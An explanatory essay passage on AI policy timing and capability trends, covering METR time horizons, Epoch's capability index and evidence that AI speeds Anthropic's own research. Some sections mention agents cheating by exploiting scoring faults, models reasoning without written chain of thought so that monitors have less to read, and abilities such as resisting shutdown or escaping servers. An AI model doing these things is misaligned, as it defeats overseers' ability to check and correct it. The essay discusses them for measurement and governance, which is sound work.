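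Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Defenders later caught up with automated testing, better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might give attackers the advantage again and put hospitals and power grids in real danger. Severe attacks like these would count as AI emergencies, so on their view there could be several before defences improve.

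### The harm that early rules can do

People who hold the second view first point out that it is hard to write a rule for something that keeps changing. A law that labelled all AI in insurance high-risk, for example, would cover both a system that decides claims and one that merely reads the text on a scanned form. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example, a law that recognises only fully automated decisions and decisions a person approves. It would discourage companies from trying better kinds of oversight that fit neither category.

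Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) similarly describes "AI" as a layered system rather than a single thing to govern. It considers where each risk arises and whether the proposed rule applies there, without denying that AI is risky. For example, a rule meant to stop someone from making a pathogen might do more good if it applied to the company that sells synthetic DNA than to the company that trains the model.

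Early rules may also entrench large firms. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Licences for powerful models would entrench large firms more directly, by reducing the number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many products would then share the flaws of the same few models, just as many computers in the 2000s shared the flaws in Microsoft Windows that let worms spread. A rule meant to prevent one kind of emergency could therefore make cascading failures more likely.

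Kapoor and Narayanan make the most careful version of this case in their 2026 essay. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures, but they think the justification must be stronger for each of these features a measure has. They also argue that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would require ever stronger powers, from licences for models to limits on what researchers may publish.

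One of the essay's historical examples is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide, so it restricted exports, proposed back doors for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that officials can misjudge a technology that is useful for both attack and defence, but not that they usually do. The essay also acknowledges that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain.

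The obvious reply is that waiting has costs too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, says that not knowing where AI is heading makes delay tempting, but that "delay carries its own risks". One is the entrenchment Collingridge described. And while a legislature can fix a badly drafted insurance rule, even if it takes years, it may be unable to repair the damage from an emergency.

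The case against haste applies most strongly to licences and bans, which can shut out competitors and are hard to reverse. It applies only weakly to incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor support and which produces the evidence needed for later rules. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the argument in their original essay doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

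### The fear of losing the lead

The US administration's main argument against strict rules is about competition. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. Earlier that month, he had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

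Trump's tone had softened by November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He accepted that AI is dangerous in some ways but treated falling behind as the greater danger.

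*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that if AI is unusually powerful, it matters all the more that Western countries keep improving their defences while their adversaries improve their means of attack. It thus treats AI's power, a common reason for caution, as a reason for speed. This reasoning works for dangers from adversaries, but a lead over them is little protection if a country's own developers lose control of their systems, and hurrying may make that more likely.

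It also assumes that managing risk conflicts with winning. A RAND paper instead describes national competition over AI as a pentathlon whose five events are advancing the technology, military power, economic adoption, dominance of the global market and managing large-scale risk. A country that develops the best models but suffers repeated accidents could lose much of what it gained.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the harm from careless use of AI falls mainly on the country that allows it, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering their standards. They compare AI with nuclear power, where there was no arms race and safety fears caused a backlash that slowed the industry in many countries. But they explicitly exclude military AI, where the fear of losing a lead is strongest, so their comparison applies to only part of the administration's case.

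### Whether the law lags at all

Some legal scholars, including Lyria Bennett Moses, doubt the pacing problem because existing law often covers a new technology. A law against fraud still applies when the fraudster uses a chatbot. On this view, counting the years since a legislature last passed an AI statute exaggerates how far behind the law is.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* concludes that US agencies should add AI to their existing mandates rather than create a new model of governance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that rules for most high-risk sectors apply whether or not a company uses AI. Aviation regulators, for example, have held AI to existing safety standards because they can already penalise companies that fall short.

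Old law sometimes fits new technologies badly, though. The legal status of small drones in the United States was uncertain until the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016, after which the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to show that regulation can help a technology spread. They also accept that the pacing problem is real, even if adoption never speeds up.

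Existing law is most useful where AI enters an activity that someone already regulates, such as flying a plane or treating a patient. It is least useful when an unreleased model escapes from its developer's servers, because the model then has no regulated use. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft but has no obvious power to make a cloud company switch off a rented computer.

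## How fast are capabilities improving?

How long institutions have before an emergency depends partly on how fast frontier AI improves. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. In November 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best agents can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's chart covers only performance on these tasks, but according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people in the industry constantly repost it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

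### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

METR first measures how long professionals take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals have about five years' experience on average, and METR pays them to work as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

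AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each, generally with the same instructions and tools. Reviewers look for runs where the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring.

The third step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. METR's original formula is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. A more able agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

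$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If *β* were 0.6, for example, it would be a fifth as long, so an agent that completed half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of two-hour tasks.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

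The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so at four times human speed an agent would finish a 40-hour task in ten hours. In an emergency, responders have to keep up with the agent's speed. However, METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the code would need less time for the same task.

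### From seven months to 89 days

In its first estimate, published in March 2025, METR found that the length of tasks the best AI models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models in 2019 could manage only tasks that take a person a few seconds.

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, about the same as in the earlier estimate. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

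Some of this speed came from METR's choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

The new tasks were soon too easy as well. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR, where she now works, had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the best model in January. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model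 failed too few tasks to show where its limit was.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### The November 2026 update

METR introduced a new set of tasks, including some much longer than the earlier ones and others that require judgement and that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for publicly available models, with an emphasis on skills that matter for AI research.

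The exponential trend continued on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is around the top of the range Cotra expected in January.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Growth is clearly faster than METR's original figure of one doubling every seven months, but these figures don't show that it sped up further during 2026. The comparison is also rough because the tasks have changed.

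Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff who marked the designs found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

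Models' judgement has also improved. A year earlier METR had rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time for judgement. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are harder to study and especially hard to quantify.

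The difference comes partly from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well where a computer can check thousands of answers, as in coding and mathematics, but less well for choosing a research direction, where the researcher may not know for a year whether the choice was good.

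Whether this weakness is reassuring depends on the emergency. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Carrying out a long plan against people trying to stop it takes more judgement. METR's results therefore suggest that AI may improve quickly at hacking while the broader abilities needed for loss of control lag behind, though the results don't measure either directly.

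### What a capability index adds

Time horizons are measured on one family of tasks, while a capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

Averaging the benchmarks would not work, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder. Epoch uses item response theory instead, a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on a comparable scale:

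$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model with an ability of 0 answers correctly 50% of the time, one with an ability of 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with an ability of 2 does so 88% of the time.

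Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 20-point difference doesn't correspond to an amount of time or money, so the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon. But it lets Epoch include tests even if nobody has measured how long they take people.

In April 2026 Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, its own mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. A pair of straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch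 could not give a precise growth rate.

The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models to work under these conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The ECI supports METR's finding that progress became faster around 2024, but it is only partly independent evidence. Epoch points out that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. Later in the year, METR estimated that progress on a version of the index at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

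### Reasoning without writing it down

Neither measure is designed to track dangerous skills. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, but a single time horizon for the whole set can't show how quickly hacking is improving. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

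The UK's AI Security Institute has measured one skill that bears directly on loss of control. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for signs of deception. A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down gives them less to read. The institute estimated that GPT-6 Astra, answering without written reasoning, has a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes on mathematics, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning.)

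That analysis used a broader set of problems and reached a similar result, probably 15 to 40 minutes and almost certainly between eight minutes and an hour. From data up to April 2026, the same team had earlier forecast that the figure could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, the figure rose to a level the team had not expected for several years.

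Thirty minutes of mathematics is far from a plan to escape a company's servers. But the result makes it harder to notice a problem, which is the first stage of a response, just as models become more capable. Institutions that relied on the forecast would have expected to have years to find another way of monitoring.

### What happens during an 18-month delay

Suppose that a law takes 18 months to start, as most measures would under one draft bill in the US Congress. If the time horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, it grows over that period by a factor of

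$$2^{18/d}$$

The table applies this to METR's estimates, starting from a horizon of one 40-hour work week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | Horizon when the law starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | 2.6 | 6 times | 6 work weeks |
| 131 days (January 2026, models since 2023) | 4.2 | 18 times | 18 work weeks |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 5.0 | 32 times | 32 work weeks |
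| 89 days (January 2026, models since 2024) | 6.2 | 71 times | 71 work weeks |

Even at the slowest rate, the agents available when the law took effect would be quite different from those its drafters knew. At the November rate, if agents could do a week's worth of programming when the law passed, they could do more than seven months' worth by the time it took effect.

Over 18 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a result more than five times as large as a doubling time of seven months. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues well beyond any task on which METR has timed people.

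### Why 32 times the horizon isn't 32 times the danger

For several reasons, the table doesn't imply that AI will be 32 times as dangerous when the law takes effect.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficulty changes with human completion time from the data, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes, so a 15-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a four-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

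Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumed, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their result mainly undermines comparisons with early models such as GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. It has little bearing on what another fivefold or thirtyfold increase would mean for an agent that already has a horizon of a week.

Danger may also increase in steps. If the shortest route to a type of attack takes an expert three months, a rise in the horizon from one week to four may add very little risk of that attack, while the next two doublings, to sixteen weeks, may add a lot. Nobody has published a list of harmful projects with their lengths, so it isn't clear where the steps are.

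A 50% success rate also means different things to different attackers. A criminal who can keep trying without penalty needs only one success. With a 10% chance each time, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But such calculations can mislead. GPT-5 failed every time on many tasks, so more attempts would not have helped. An operation that has to stay hidden is harder. If it needs five tasks in a row to succeed, each with a 50% chance, and can't recover from a failure, it succeeds about 3% of the time.

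METR's tasks also have no opponent, whereas a bank's security staff change passwords and disconnect machines when they see an intruder.

Officials can still infer from the time horizon that assumptions about what agents cannot do need checking every few months, even if they don't know whether the danger has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

### How uncertain the figures are

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain, but the doubling time is more robust. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. That was more precise than estimates from the earlier set of tasks, where the upper limit had been more than four times the central estimate. METR (2026) later reported that a correction to its statistical method reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. It noted that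 its results were becoming more sensitive to methodological choices as models approached the limit of what its tasks could measure.

The human times are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths in the January set were experts' estimates, because METR had no usable timings. Most of the task lengths in the November set were also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

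If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, agents would reach any given horizon only a little over four months later than the chart implies, assuming the November doubling rate.

An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler gives an example that the published data cannot rule out. METR may have assigned the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them faster than others would have. In that case, the long tasks are longer than METR records, and horizons are growing faster than it estimates. Guesses about very long tasks could also be wrong in the other direction. People routinely misjudge how long a project will take, and METR can't correct an expert's guess about a two-month task until somebody does it.

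### Tests and real work

A larger objection is that agents do much better on METR's tasks than in ordinary work. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, and that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

Two developers have now published internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.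 A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports these lengths as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart using the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

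If that 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay the effects of AI progress by about 18 months without slowing them. That is roughly five doublings at the November rate of one every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, institutions will have more and more extra time, and the 3.6-month doubling time will be a poor guide to progress outside tests.

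These numbers call for caution because they cover only a few months and two companies, and because the 80% horizon is very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for any person or agent to do, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon may then fall to minutes even if it is good at long tasks. MIT Technology Review reported that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

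It also said readers had often misinterpreted METR's original chart because the measure is complicated. Kapoor told the magazine that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. His reaction fits his view that benchmark progress overstates how soon AI will change the world. But METR's new results also show the models improving at the tasks he considers more informative.

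Models can also fail at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each, the average fell to 86%. One weaker model scored less than 20%.

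The best models' mistakes clustered on particular questions, mostly ones about images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models. Because of this clustering, the best models got all 16 answers right in more than 61% of families, the rate expected of a model that is right 97% of the time with independent errors.

The exam makes the models look weaker than they are in one respect, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. On a single try, individual people averaged about 91% on the original question of each family, which was below the best models' accuracy. There is no figure for how consistent people would be over 16 attempts.

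Inconsistency makes a long covert operation more likely to fail, but it can also cause accidents. A hospital or power company that has seen a model succeed hundreds of times may trust it with work on which it will occasionally fail for no obvious reason. Some of the emergencies people fear are accidents of this kind.

### What measurement would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the doubling time on real work. Researchers could draw tasks at random from what employees at several companies do, discard those that people can't complete, and give the rest to both agents and people. Markers would judge the results without knowing whether an agent or a person had produced them. Repeating this every three months, with some older models included each time, would show whether agents are improving as fast on real work as on tests.

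The two sides expect the horizon on real work to grow at different rates. If it also doubles about every four months, the emergency argument is right about speed, and an 18-month delay would be very damaging. If it doubles once a year, it would grow less than threefold during that delay, and Naam's criticism holds. OpenAI's data are a start, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not released figures of the same detail and quality. His own estimates rest on only a few months of growth.

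Even with a good figure for office work, testers could not measure the danger without time horizons for particular harmful abilities, such as breaking into a defended network or continuing to run after someone tries to shut the system down. They could measure these in closed test environments, with human defenders who also have AI tools. They should report how long the agent takes, because responders would have to act faster than that. For operations in which one mistake would expose the agent, they should also report horizons at success rates well above 50%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

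The tests take time to build. Timing four people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take 120 person-months of skilled work. At the November rate, agents would go from week-long tasks to month-long ones in less than eight months, so METR would have to start hiring now to have the timings ready in time.

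## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The doubling times that METR and Epoch AI measured will soon be out of date if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. AI research acceleration is the factor by which the use of AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. At a factor of two, developers make two years of ordinary progress in one year. If a law took effect 18 months after it was drafted, models would by then have advanced by three years of ordinary progress.

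The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build their own successors faster, with little human work. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which only computing power limits the pace. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has reached that stage. The evidence so far is about a milder form, in which people still direct the research and AI speeds it up.

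### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent eleven weeks on it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

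The main evidence that outsiders can see is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The true uncertainty is larger because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

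When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make any later growth look faster.

It is also unclear whether the rate of progress changed or Anthropic made a single large jump with its Mythos models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have used an unusual amount of computing power, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. But METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's figures on training compute, was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. Newer, unreleased models also continued the steeper trend. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's points in *dprkay's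 Shortform* on LessWrong and found that they also fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would still mean that progress sped up.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have multiplied that rate by about 1.7.

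The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed of progress. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more with AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

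Outsiders can't check METR's guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster, which is a plausible commercial reason, and METR was free to say where the redactions mattered. But the published AECI results are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so METR's confidence in "about twice" comes largely from data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

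The finding is best treated as a well-informed account that readers cannot fully check. METR's good record and its criticism of the company that gave it access count in its favour. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. But METR was not certain even after seeing the hidden evidence, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it might therefore narrow the dispute without ending it.

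### Anthropic's own figures and its threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of AI's share of its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that work was on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

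By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. The rise is striking even if the ratings are rough, but they came from a model in the same family as the one under study, which is not ideal.

We also can't tell how much AI speeds up research just from the share of the work it does. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the tasks in a project, but the other 10% used to take half the time. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. OpenAI found that its agents' contribution to its own research was similarly uneven across tasks. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up very little of their output.

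In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By her summary, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

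In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "well short" of such a doubling. In August it said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reported, and that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. The private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. By early November Anthropic had told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

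In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. A government that relied on the company's public statements could therefore have learned of the crossing about four months late. This could happen without bad faith, because when the threshold is a factor of two and the uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to three, staff can honestly disagree for months about whether the models have crossed it.

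### Cotra's calculation

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

The first separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *s* that of algorithmic efficiency, both in doublings a year. If compute keeps growing as before, and overall progress doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor *m* such that

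$$c + ms = 2(c+s), \quad\text{so}\quad m = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, *c*/*s* is 0.5 and *m* is 2.5. If algorithms and compute contributed equally, *m* is 3. Cotra estimates that *m* is 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

The second step goes from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine inputs:

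$$m = L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers, *E* is any change in computing power for experiments beyond the usual growth, and *α* is the weight of labour. If labour and computing power matter equally (*α* = 0.5) and computing power grows as usual (*E* = 1), then *L* is *m* squared, or between 4 and 9.

She then adjusts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need even more help to keep up the pace. Her rough figure for today is 10, as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read and type ten times faster. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

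### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The result depends most on the assumption that the pace of progress has doubled. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers, the same reasoning gives an *m* of 1.6 to 1.8. Researchers would then be about 2.6 to 3.2 times faster, which is a large gain in productivity but much less than tenfold.

The ratio of compute growth to algorithmic growth matters less but is also uncertain. The growth rates in the CFG paper and the *International AI Safety Report* are about fivefold a year for the compute used in the largest training runs and threefold a year for algorithms. Using these rates would raise *m* to 3.5 and its square to 12, but Anthropic's rates may be different.

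Squaring *m* is right only if labour and experiments have equal weight. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55 for labour but finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much faster researchers would have to work, before any adjustment for diminishing returns.

| Weight of labour (*α*) | If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast | If it is 3 times as fast |
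|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |

Anthropic's April estimate was near the bottom of this table. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research considered this far too high and put the requirement at about fivefold. It interpreted the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. What an official should expect from a staff survey depends on which estimate is right. A reported 12-fold gain would be reassuring if the requirement is 40-fold, but it would already exceed a fivefold requirement.

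The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments grew as usual. If Anthropic had doubled that computing power by moving computers from other work, researchers would have to be only about three times faster for *m* to reach 2.5. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

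### What the researchers' own productivity suggests

Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a trial in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey, reported in May, METR (2026) found that people said AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. People can do a task faster with AI and still gain little if they would otherwise have skipped it.

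A controlled experiment would be better, but the obvious one, which compares developers working with and without AI, no longer works. METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools and a larger group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the results probably understated the benefit.

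Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the gain from what researchers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI does not help with the rest. With a Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code then makes a researcher

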